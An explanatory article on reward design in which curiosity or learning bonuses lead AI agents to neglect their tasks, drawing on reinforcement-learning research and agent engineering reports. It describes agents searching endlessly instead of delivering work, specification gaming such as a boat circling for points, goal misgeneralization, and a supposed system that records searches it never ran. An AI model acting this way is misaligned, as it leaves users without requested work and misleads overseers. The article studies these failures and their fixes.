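# When an AI system puts its own learning before its user: rewards and goals that overvalue information and self-improvement

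## What it means for a system to put learning before its user

An AI system puts learning before its user when it keeps gathering information, experimenting or improving itself at the expense of the work its user asked it to do. The subject is part of AI alignment, the study of how to build systems that do what people intend, and most of it concerns objectives, which are the scores, rules and instructions that shape what a system does. Learning is usually worth the effort, since an assistant that never looked anything up would write poor reports. It becomes a problem when the objective rewards it too heavily, includes no penalty for it, or can always be better met by more of it.

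Suppose a user asks an assistant for a short report on a company's suppliers, due that afternoon. After half an hour, the assistant has found enough to write the report, but it keeps researching. It looks into a subsidiary and the subsidiary's former directors, then searches for a filing that does not exist. At five o'clock, the user has a long log of searches but no report.

Engineers have seen similar faults. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which one agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop, splits a question among several others. Early versions started fifty helpers for a simple query or searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. In simulated runs, the engineers saw agents continue when they already had sufficient results. Anthropic calls overinvestment in simple queries a common failure of those versions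 but gives no rate. Simply cutting the searching could make answers worse, however. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that one factor, the amount of text an agent processed, explained 80% of the variance in performance.

### Rewards for the task and rewards for learning

A system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, usually the user. In reinforcement learning, designers let a program act, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Task reward is the part of that number meant to measure how well the program did what the principal asked. It is often infrequent, perhaps coming only at the end of a long game, and a program that has never reached the end has nothing to learn from. Designers may therefore add a learning reward, which is given for novelty, surprise, information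 or improvement rather than for the task. Researchers also call this intrinsic reward, curiosity reward or an exploration bonus. Exploration means acting to learn rather than to get the best result now known.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of combining the two:

total reward = task reward + weight × learning reward

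The weight sets how much task reward a unit of learning is worth, and designers can let it shrink over time. With the second term added, the behaviour that earns the highest total may not be the one that does the task best. Caron and colleagues warn that if the added term persists, it may lead a trained agent away from the best solution.

Even a small learning reward can keep an agent investigating for ever. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 10 for delivering the report, and delivery ends the episode, the stretch of activity over which its rewards add up. Suppose also a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so that a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. Delaying delivery by one step then lowers its value by 0.1, from 10 to 9.9. If each step of investigation brings a learning reward of 0.2, with the weight already included, the agent always gains more from another step than it loses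 by the delay. Investigating for ever is worth 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 20, compared with 10 for delivering at once.

If the learning reward halves at every step instead, it runs 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. The first step of investigation still raises the agent's total reward, the second leaves it unchanged and the third lowers it, so the agent delivers after one or two steps with a total of 10.1. Investigating forever would now earn only about 0.4.

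With a constant learning reward, an agent gains by delaying its task whenever that reward is larger than (1 − discount factor) × task reward. Raising the task reward therefore helps. At 30, each step of delay loses the agent 0.3, so a bonus of 0.2 no longer makes delay worthwhile. Patience makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.999, each step of delay at the original task reward loses only 0.01, and the same bonus, collected forever, is worth 200. Long projects need patient agents, so a small constant bonus does the most damage on the jobs where persistence is most useful.

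Whether a real learning reward stays constant or fades depends on what it measures. One common type divides a fixed amount by the number of times the agent has already tried an action in a given situation. This reward shrinks with repetition, but every new situation earns the full amount, and the web always has another new page. A reward for prediction error may not fade even if the agent stays in one place. An agent with this reward can watch random noise on a television indefinitely, because the next picture is never predictable. Information gain, by contrast, measures in bits how much an observation reduces uncertainty. Caron and colleagues prove that rewards based on it fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works.

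### A faulty objective and a faulty lesson

An assistant that never stops investigating may have been trained on a flawed reward, or it may have learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent steering a boat in the game Coast Runners received rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Like the agent in the calculation above, it could finish for a one-time reward or keep collecting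 rewards from a detour.

Goal misgeneralization happens without any mistake in the reward or other training feedback. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term for a system that keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal, one that fitted the training cases equally well. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, in which the model had to ask the user for the unknown values. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted "ask for whatever you lack" and "always ask something first" equally well, and the model's behaviour matched the second rule.

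In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world, where it earned rewards for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. The agent kept collecting shields it no longer needed after the monsters were gone, so it gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, did not make this mistake.

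The two diagnoses lead to different fixes. If the designers rewarded the assistant for each source it consulted, endless consulting is specification gaming, and they need to change the reward. If they rewarded only good, punctual reports, but every practice question needed hours of research, the assistant may keep researching for hours when a question needs five minutes. In that case, the designers can keep the reward but need to vary the practice questions more. A user who sees only that the report is missing cannot tell which of these happened.

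### Five routes to the same neglect

Objectives can lead to this behaviour in at least five ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

- Designers pay for learning as a bonus. This is the formula above with a weight that is too high or a learning reward that does not fade.
- Designers make learning the whole goal. The task reward drops out, and the user's request counts only as a source of information. Such an agent has no reason to finish anything.
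- The design obliges the system to keep experimenting. Under a simple rule called ε-greedy, an agent takes a random action in some fixed share of cases. Unless someone lowers that share, some users will always get the experiment instead of the best known answer. A designer can also set a quota, and Caron and colleagues note that the bonus formula amounts to one: earn as much task reward as possible, subject to a minimum amount of exploration.
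- Learning helps with some other goal. Nobody pays for it directly, but it becomes an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps to reach something else. The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out if the system learns some fact first, and for a limited task it soon falls below the cost of finding out. Under an unbounded objective, where more of something always counts as better, it may not.
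- Nobody charges for learning. An outcome reward pays only for the final result, such as a correct answer, whatever steps led to it. Ten searches and two hundred earn the same, although the user waits longer and pays more. In the calculation above this is a discount factor of 1: delay is free, so even a minute improvement in the odds of a correct answer justifies another search.

Instructions can leave the same gap as rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* lists a prompt with no clear definition of done as a common reason the model keeps exploring options when a simple answer was available. OpenAI also tells developers that the later GPT-5.5 can search unnecessarily when higher effort is combined with weak stopping criteria or open-ended tool access. Both are a vendor's advice rather than experiments, but they agree with what Anthropic's engineers saw.

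Designers can also create a learning bonus without meaning to. They often infer a reward function from people's choices between samples of behaviour instead of writing one by hand. People tend to favour a step because of what it should lead to. A rater might approve when an assistant opens a promising source, expecting a good report to follow, and the inferred function would then reward opening sources. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, and the training method treats their choices as judgements of the step alone, the inferred reward ranks behaviour by its future prospects and no longer reflects what is good in itself.

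How much harm comes from confusing means with end depends on the environment. The main example from Marklund and colleagues has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing and has only a small chance of leaving at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step, and after that the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. Suppose the inferred reward mistakenly assigns M/20 to the intermediate state, and the agent leaves the common state about once in a hundred steps. Under the inferred reward, pursuing the goal yields roughly M/100 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields M/20. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and end, however slight, has this effect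 once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

The theorem covers only that three-state world. As evidence from a richer one, they cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent following an inferred reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. Delivering a report has both properties their argument needs, because it happens once and another source is always available.

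### What changes when the system is in use

Most deployed systems, meaning those at work for real users, have fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and receive no reward while they work. The supplier-report assistant therefore need not be comparing 20 with 10. The calculation describes what training would push an agent towards, and any effect on the user comes later, through the habits that training left behind.

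A trained agent may not change its behaviour even when it can observe its reward. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert who always knew that order. At test time, they replaced the expert with a partner who took a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner even though it could observe its score falling. It should have explored instead, so its habit of following led to too little learning rather than too much.

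Some companies keep training their systems with live users, as Cursor has done with its coding assistant. Reward can then correct a bad habit, but only after the habit has had its effects. In another grid world from Shah and colleagues, an agent that never stopped learning was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As the agent became more skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest, then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to chop sustainably. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never grew back.

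If a trained system acts out of habit, it matters whether pursuing reward is one of its habits. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it probably will not be the main one. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so those routines grow stronger. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but its past training has given it no reason to press the button. Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce reward-seekers, because the same selection favours everything that goes along with reward, including doing the task. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it.

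Turner limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments. He wrote that when a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should select for it over time. He added that one could expect a system to settle on the task instead only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. A reward with a learning bonus fails that condition because it also rewards something other than the task. Language models also weaken Turner's case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since given up the part of his argument that assumed otherwise.

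For a user waiting on a report, this dispute matters less than it might seem. On Turner's own account, rewarding searches strengthened the habit of searching, so the assistant will search too much whether or not anything in it represents reward. The two views differ on how far the problem spreads. A habit should show up mainly in tasks that resemble the ones where searching was rewarded. A system that pursued the reward itself might also find ways of getting it that no training task contained, such as recording searches it never ran.

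## Game-playing agents paid for surprise

Video games offer the clearest evidence on rewards for learning, because the game score measures performance on the task separately from any other reward the agent receives. Researchers can reward an agent for surprise, then check the score to see whether it plays worse.

Researchers reward game-playing agents for surprise when task reward is rare, because many agents begin by acting at random and rely on luck for their first success. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) argue in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that this is likely to be futile in all but the simplest environments. Their agent for Super Mario Bros. had 14 actions to choose from, and a long jump could require the same action 12 times in a row. An agent choosing at random would manage that about once in 57 trillion attempts. Repeating each chosen action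 six times during training raised the chance to one in 196, but the agent still had to clear one obstacle after another to finish a level.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested whether an added reward for surprise helps an agent when task rewards are rare. In a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With only this task reward, it did not find the goal in any trial. With the added reward for surprise, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The same bonus, with an untuned weight of 0.01, also improved the score in four of five Atari games with rare rewards.

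### How an agent earns a reward for surprise

The idea goes back to the early 1990s. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) describes a controller that chooses actions, connected to a world model that learns to predict what the controller will observe next. The controller seeks out situations in which it expects to learn something about its environment.

Pathak and colleagues built a version that works from the images on a game screen. At each step:

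1. A neural network compresses the current image into a list of numbers, called features.
2. The agent chooses an action, and a second network predicts the features of the next image from the current features and that action.
3. The game produces the next image, and the first network computes its actual features.
4. The agent receives a learning reward proportional to the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, plus any task reward.
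5. The second network trains on what happened, so its prediction should be better the next time the agent takes the same step.

The learning reward is (η/2) × (predicted features − actual features)², summed over all the features, where η is a scaling factor. If the network predicts the features (2, 5) and the game produces (2, 9), the squared difference is 16, and with η at 0.01 the agent earns 0.08. If the prediction improves to (2, 8) by the next visit, the same step earns 0.005. The agent therefore earns more by going where the network still predicts poorly.

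The choice of features matters because much of what an agent sees is unpredictable and irrelevant. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting each pixel would keep earning reward for watching the leaves, since no model could forecast where every leaf will be. They therefore trained the first network to work out which action the agent took from the images before and after a step. The leaves do not help with that task, so the training does not push the network to include them in its features.

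Agents can learn a lot from this reward alone. Burda and colleagues ran it in 54 environments with no task reward, and the agents with Pathak's features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. They suggest this happens because game designers put new sights along the route to success. Agents also learned to stay alive, because dying sends a player back to the start, which the agent already predicts well.

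When novelty conflicts with the task, an agent rewarded for novelty pursues novelty. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than agents that acted at random. When Burda and colleagues had curious agents control both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator. The agents were rewarded for novelty rather than for winning points, so they had a reason to keep the rally going.

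### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues then tried to make their own method fail by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They kept both the task reward at the goal and the curiosity reward.

The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features tested, but when the experiment ran for long enough, agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The popular story, in which a curious agent sits in front of the screen forever, therefore overstates the result.

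Pathak's features did not solve this problem because the agent had the remote control. The features exclude things the agent's actions do not affect, such as leaves, but changing the channel visibly affects the screen. The network needs to represent the screen to work out that the agent pressed the button, and the next picture is still unpredictable.

The reward persists because random events stay surprising even after the agent has learned all it can about them. Burda and colleagues define surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If pressing a button switches a television to one of eight equally likely channels, a fully trained model gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press brings 3 bits of surprise. A corridor that always looks the same brings 0 bits once the model has learned it. With a weight of 0.01 per bit and a discount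 factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever is worth 0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 3, compared with 1 for reaching the goal immediately and ending the episode. This is the same constant learning reward as in the supplier-report example.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that, with unlimited experience, the reward for prediction error settles at the entropy of the next observation, its average unpredictability even to a perfect model. The reward falls to zero only where the environment is fully predictable.

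Prediction error combines randomness that no amount of experience will remove (aleatoric uncertainty) with the agent's own ignorance, which shrinks as it learns (epistemic uncertainty). An agent exploring for a purpose should look for what it can still learn, but it is rewarded for the total error.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) splits prediction error further, into noise, bias and variance. Variance here is the error from having seen too little data, and it is the part worth seeking. Bias is the error of a predictor too simple to represent what it sees, which can make something orderly as unpredictable as static. In a later paper, the same group gives the example of a curious warehouse robot that might get stuck watching another robot because it does not understand the other's goal.

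Schmidhuber's 1991 system already addressed this problem by rewarding the controller for improvement in the reliability of its predictions rather than for their errors. Predictions about static never improve, so static earns no reward. In a test in an artificial, partly random environment, Schmidhuber found that this could work better than earlier systems that explored by methods such as random search. But improvement is hard to measure when the predictions are about something as complex as a stream of images. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it.

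### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, took a more direct approach. Their aleatoric mapping agent predicts the next image and also how far that prediction is likely to be wrong because of noise. It then earns:

learning reward = squared prediction error − η × predicted variance

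The variance in this formula is the predicted spread of the noise, and η controls how much of it the agent subtracts. If the squared error on a television screen averages 9, and the network learns to predict a variance of 9, the average reward at η = 1 is zero. In an unexplored room, the squared error can exceed the predicted variance, leaving a positive reward.

A network could attribute all its errors to noise by predicting enormous noise everywhere, so its training penalizes predictions of noise, with a weight called λ. Mavor-Parker and colleagues first checked the method on handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor kept producing much larger rewards for the random pairs, but the new method learned to give both kinds of pair equal rewards.

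They then placed agents in grid worlds with four or six rooms. One action served as the remote control, and its only effect was to replace about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An ordinary curious agent visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected.

That result depended on the settings, as a separate set of runs in the grid worlds shows:

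| Share of predicted noise subtracted (η) | Cost of predicting noise (λ) | New states visited without television | New states visited with television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 115 | 107 |
| 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 | 3 |

The agent lost 8 of its 100 new states to the television with λ at 0.1, and 80 of 85 with λ at 1. These counts come from an early version of the code and cover only one of 16 copies of the agent running in parallel, so the comparison between settings is more informative than the totals. A designer who did not know that the environment was noisy would have no obvious reason to choose the setting that works. The choice of λ mattered much less in Super Mario Bros.

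Rival methods were more fragile than researchers had assumed. Random network distillation gives the agent an image and rewards it for errors in predicting the output of a second network, whose weights are random but fixed. The same image always produces the same output, so the agent should in principle be able to learn it. But when Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that filled the screen with random photographs, the agent also got trapped. They suggest that there were too many new pictures. Another method trains several predictors and rewards the agent when they disagree, on the theory that they will eventually agree about noise. It coped with the television in the grid world but failed in the games.

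Another weakness of the aleatoric mapping agent, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge, is that its estimates of noise may be unreliable in situations unlike those it has trained on. This matters because a curious agent seeks out unfamiliar situations.

Jarrett and colleagues at DeepMind proposed judging an agent's predictions in hindsight. They compare this to a bet on a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but once told what number the die showed, the player finds the loss obvious and has nothing more to learn about the game. Their agent learns to summarize whatever was unpredictable about each outcome, tries to reconstruct the outcome using that summary, and earns a reward for the errors that remain. A second term discourages the agent from including anything it could have predicted, since a summary that copied the whole outcome would remove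 all reward. They report state-of-the-art exploration of Montezuma's Revenge in a version where the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a natural noisy television in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which a getaway car moves through mazes, robs banks and avoids police. The banks appear in random places each time the car moves to another maze. An agent with Pathak's curiosity reward and no task reward ended up repeatedly driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks' new locations or the explosions.

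This behaviour scored well by accident. According to the 2021 version of the work, banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which raised the score. An agent that subtracted the noise covered more of the maze but earned fewer points. In the 2022 experiments, another noise-subtracting agent learned that the police would not chase it if it never robbed a bank, so it could explore undisturbed for very long episodes. It avoided the noise but ignored the aim of the game. Neither agent was rewarded for robbing banks, so their training had not failed. The results show that a better measure of learning does not remove the conflict between learning and the task.

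### Protecting the task reward

Even with noise removed from the reward, most of what an agent could learn has nothing to do with its task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) show this with a small map in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. An agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a goal near the top. A corridor at the bottom contains red dots that move to new places in each episode and are easy to reach but earn no points. An agent rewarded for both the task and novelty could spend its time exploring the corridor and never find the goal. On average, it did worse than an agent with no novelty reward.

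Lowering the weight on curiosity would help there but hurt in a maze like Burda's, and designers usually do not know in advance which kind of problem they face. Chen and colleagues tested several weights on a selection of Atari games and found none that consistently improved performance. One weight substantially improved the agent's performance in James Bond but worsened it in Yars' Revenge.

Their alternative is a constraint. The agent should earn as much total reward as possible, but only by behaving in ways that earn as much task reward as the best possible agent concerned with the task alone. In principle, curiosity may then choose only among behaviours that are equally good at the task. In practice, nobody knows how much the best agent would earn, so Chen and colleagues train a stand-in for it. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization or EIPO, works roughly as follows:

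1. It trains one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, on task reward alone, and another on task reward plus curiosity.
2. It estimates how much task reward each policy earns.
3. If the curious policy earns less, the method raises a number α. If it earns more, the method lowers α.
4. It trains the curious policy on (1 + α) × task reward + curiosity reward, then repeats the comparison.

For example, if the curious policy earns 40 points of task reward and the other earns 50, the gap is 10. With a step size of 0.01, α rises by 0.1, and the task counts for more in the next round. On the small map, α fell during roughly the first half-million steps, while the agent was still searching. It levelled off when the agent found the goal and rose after about a million steps, so the agent moved from exploring to the task without a preset schedule.

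Chen and colleagues then compared methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. They measured the probability, across the games, that a run with one method would outscore a run with another. For random network distillation with a fixed weight against task reward alone, the probability was 0.49, so adding curiosity was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. For EIPO against task reward alone, it was 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.67. A related method that only kept the two policies similar did not have this advantage, which suggests that EIPO's constraint was responsible.

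Fading curiosity out during training also worked better than keeping its weight fixed, but EIPO still beat the fading schedule with a probability of 0.59. One reason is that some games require more exploration late in training. In Carnival, the EIPO agent's score jumped near the end, as the method shifted weight back towards curiosity. A fading schedule would have reduced the curiosity bonus at that point instead of raising it.

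EIPO does not guarantee that curiosity won't hurt performance on the task. Its 0.65 probability of beating task reward alone means that it failed to do so in about a third of comparisons. EIPO also measures its policy against one that is still learning, and if neither has found the task reward, their equal scores don't show how much they are missing. On the games where curiosity helps most, EIPO averaged 436, compared with 427 for the best version with a fixed weight, but the uncertainty around both figures was so large that they are effectively tied. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with Pathak's version of curiosity.

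### Rewards that lead to poor exploration

An agent rewarded for learning can fail to learn well, as well as neglecting its task. The discussion so far has considered only the neglect. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by working out mathematically which behaviour would maximise each reward. They did not train any agents, so imperfect training cannot explain the failures they found.

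Their example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine into one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes blank. In play mode, the display never shows this, but it stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, produced by a rule the agent already knows. In both modes, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings.

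Inspection is clearly the better way to learn. An agent that inspected could simulate everything the display would have shown, because it knows the rule. An agent that played cannot reconstruct the answer it skipped, because an alarm that has been silent so far may still ring later. Viteri and colleagues measure the loss as the worst-case error of the best possible reconstruction. For the agent that played, this error is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

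Several standard learning rewards nevertheless favour play:

- **Counts.** Play produces a greater variety of observations, so a reward that shrinks with repetition favours it. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that earns the maximum skips inspection.
- **Prediction error.** The agent starts out believing that the alarm is equally likely to ring or not. The answer from inspection comes with a random colour, which makes four equally likely results and 2 bits of surprise. The first display in play mode is a random choice among four labels, also worth 2 bits. The reward is the same whether the agent learns something or sees noise, and in play mode the random colours go on paying afterwards.
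- **Empowerment.** This reward measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In play mode, the agent can choose the next digit, which is worth 1 bit whenever the display is due to change. A blank display gives it no influence.

Information gain does much better than rewards for surprise in this environment. It favours inspection whenever the agent discounts later rewards, however slightly, or totals its rewards over any fixed period. It fails to favour inspection only if the agent adds up rewards for ever without discounting. The total is then 2 bits in either mode, because an agent that plays and listens indefinitely also becomes almost certain, on average, whether the alarm will ring. An agent that maximises this total might therefore choose either mode.

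Another of their examples shows how a reward can favour slow learning. Four unknown bits make 16 equally likely possibilities. The agent can either learn all four bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One proposed reward adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four bits at once moves one probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 from 1/16 to 0, for a reward of 1.875. Learning a single bit halves the number of possibilities and gives a reward of 1, so learning three in sequence gives 3, even though the agent ends up knowing less. Information gain is 4 bits for the complete answer and 3 for the partial one, so using it as the reward favours learning all four.

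Viteri and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agent gives each of them some initial probability, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher undiscounted total of information gain. The theorem does not cover the alarm example, because the alarm could ring after any number of steps, which gives infinitely many possibilities. They disclose that AI assistants contributed throughout, including to the proofs, and they have published computer-checkable versions of some of the proofs. Their work concerns perfect optimisation in tiny worlds, so it does not show how often trained agents make these mistakes.

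### Whether capable systems need a curiosity drive

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a curiosity drive is needed for capability but harms alignment. If he is right, developers cannot leave the drive out without making the system less capable.

In Burda's maze, the agent without a curiosity reward learned nothing, which supports the claim about capability for tasks where success is rare. The Atari results suggest the need is less general. Across 61 games, a curiosity reward with a fixed weight helped about as often as it hurt, and Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that such bonuses had not become a standard part of the leading methods.

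Language models may need such a bonus less than these agents did. A model already trained on a large amount of text does not begin by acting at random, and if it solves some problems unaided, it can learn from the task reward. The bonus is more attractive for problems the model never solves, but surprise would be a risky measure of learning there. A random string of characters is harder to predict than any sensible sentence, so a model rewarded for improbable text could earn the bonus by producing noise. Burda and colleagues warned more generally that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress.

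As for the harm, Chen's corridor is a small example, since novelty there was easier to get than the task reward.

The best reply to Byrnes is that an agent may need curiosity during training but not afterwards. Designers can reduce the curiosity bonus as the agent begins to succeed, or use a constraint such as Chen's to give the task priority. In the games where curiosity helped most, EIPO appeared to keep the benefits of curiosity, though the results were noisy, so giving the task priority need not make an agent less capable.

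This reply is convincing for an agent that trains on one game and then stops learning, but weaker for a system that has to keep learning while people use it. Carnival suggests that even in a single game, designers cannot always tell when exploration has stopped being useful, and for an assistant that meets unfamiliar problems every day, it may never stop being useful. Removing the bonus may not remove the behaviour either, since a trained agent can keep a habit it no longer needs, like the shield-collecting agent of Shah and colleagues.

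## Agents whose only goal is knowledge

Designers of game-playing agents usually reward surprise to help the agents reach a high score. In 2011, Laurent Orseau, who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, described knowledge-seeking agents that have no task reward. Their only objective is to find out how their environment works.

Agents whose only goal is knowledge belong to universal reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent should behave when it knows almost nothing about its environment in advance. Its central agent is AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) stress in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI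 and its relatives are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms.

A knowledge-seeking agent reasons as AIXI does, but its goal is to gain knowledge rather than reward. It is a clean test case for neglect of the user because an idealised agent has no bugs or habits left over from training, so whatever it does follows from its objective and its beliefs.

### Information gain and surprise

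The agent begins with a list of hypotheses about its environment and a probability for each, which together form its prior. It then repeats four steps:

1. It takes an action and observes the result.
2. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to this result.
3. It rescales the products so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are its posterior.
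4. It compares its uncertainty before and after, using entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the hypotheses.

The fall in entropy is the information gain:

information gain = entropy of the prior − entropy of the posterior

Suppose an agent has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and it considers both equally likely. The entropy of its belief is 1 bit. If it tosses the coin and sees tails, it knows the coin is fair, so the entropy falls to zero and the agent gains 1 bit of information. If it sees heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to 2/3 and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits, a gain of only 0.08. Heads has a probability of 3/4 and tails 1/4, so the average gain from the first toss is 0.31 bits.

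In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined an information-seeking agent that maximises this quantity. Orseau's original entropy-seeking agent is instead rewarded for surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what it saw. The first toss brings an average surprise of 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 is information about the coin. The other 0.5 is noise, because the coin is fair half the time and the toss then adds one bit of chance.

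As the agent keeps tossing a fair coin, the reward for information gain approaches zero, while the reward for surprise stays close to 1 bit per toss. This is the same problem as the noisy television, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the entropy-seeking agent as distracted by noise.

The two objectives coincide when the environment has no randomness, as Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. They can differ if the environment might stop responding. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent choosing between two actions in one of two equally likely environments. The informative action reveals which environment the agent is in, but works only one time in ten, and otherwise the environment ends. The uninformative action works half the time and shows a 0 whenever it does. The entropy-seeking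 agent values the informative action at 0.43 and the uninformative one at 0.5, so it chooses the uninformative one. Rescaling the probabilities so that the agent always assumes another observation will come removes the error.

Information gain can be negative even when an agent learns something important. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one hypothesis and then sees something nine times as likely under the only rival hypothesis. It now considers the two equally likely, so its entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1, an information gain of −0.53 bits. This gives the agent no reason to avoid evidence, because the gain it expects from an observation, averaged over everything it might see, is never negative.

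Leike and Hutter report that both agents are guaranteed to do as well eventually, each by its own measure, as the best possible agent in any deterministic environment that a program could compute. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict what would have happened if it had acted differently. For AIXI, the guarantee about prediction covers only the reward from its own behaviour.

None of these results establishes how long the learning takes. A program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking agent and improve its answer the longer it runs, but nobody can tell how close the answer is at any point. Some questions may also stay open forever. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Observations can rule out each such date once it has passed, but a later date always remains possible.

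### Three knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides built simplified versions of these agents and ran them in a 10 × 10 grid maze. One tile contained a dispenser, which gave a reward with probability 0.75 at each step an agent spent there. An agent designed to maximize reward should find the dispenser and stay on it. The agents planned six steps ahead by simulating possible futures. Each run lasted 200 steps, and Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs.

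One demonstration placed a noise source next to the starting position. The source drew random observations from a set so large that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the noise. So did a variant whose reward is the negative of the probability itself, which caps the reward for rare events. The information-seeking agent ignored the noise and explored normally.

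In other runs, the dispenser was the only source of randomness. Some agents knew the layout of the maze and only had to find the dispenser. Others had to learn about each tile separately. The table shows the average share of the maze that each agent explored, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
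| Entropy-seeking, reward capped | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, reward not capped | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

When only the dispenser's location was unknown, the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. Every action was then equally worthless to it, so it wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed on the dispenser because it was the only thing in the maze that was still unpredictable.

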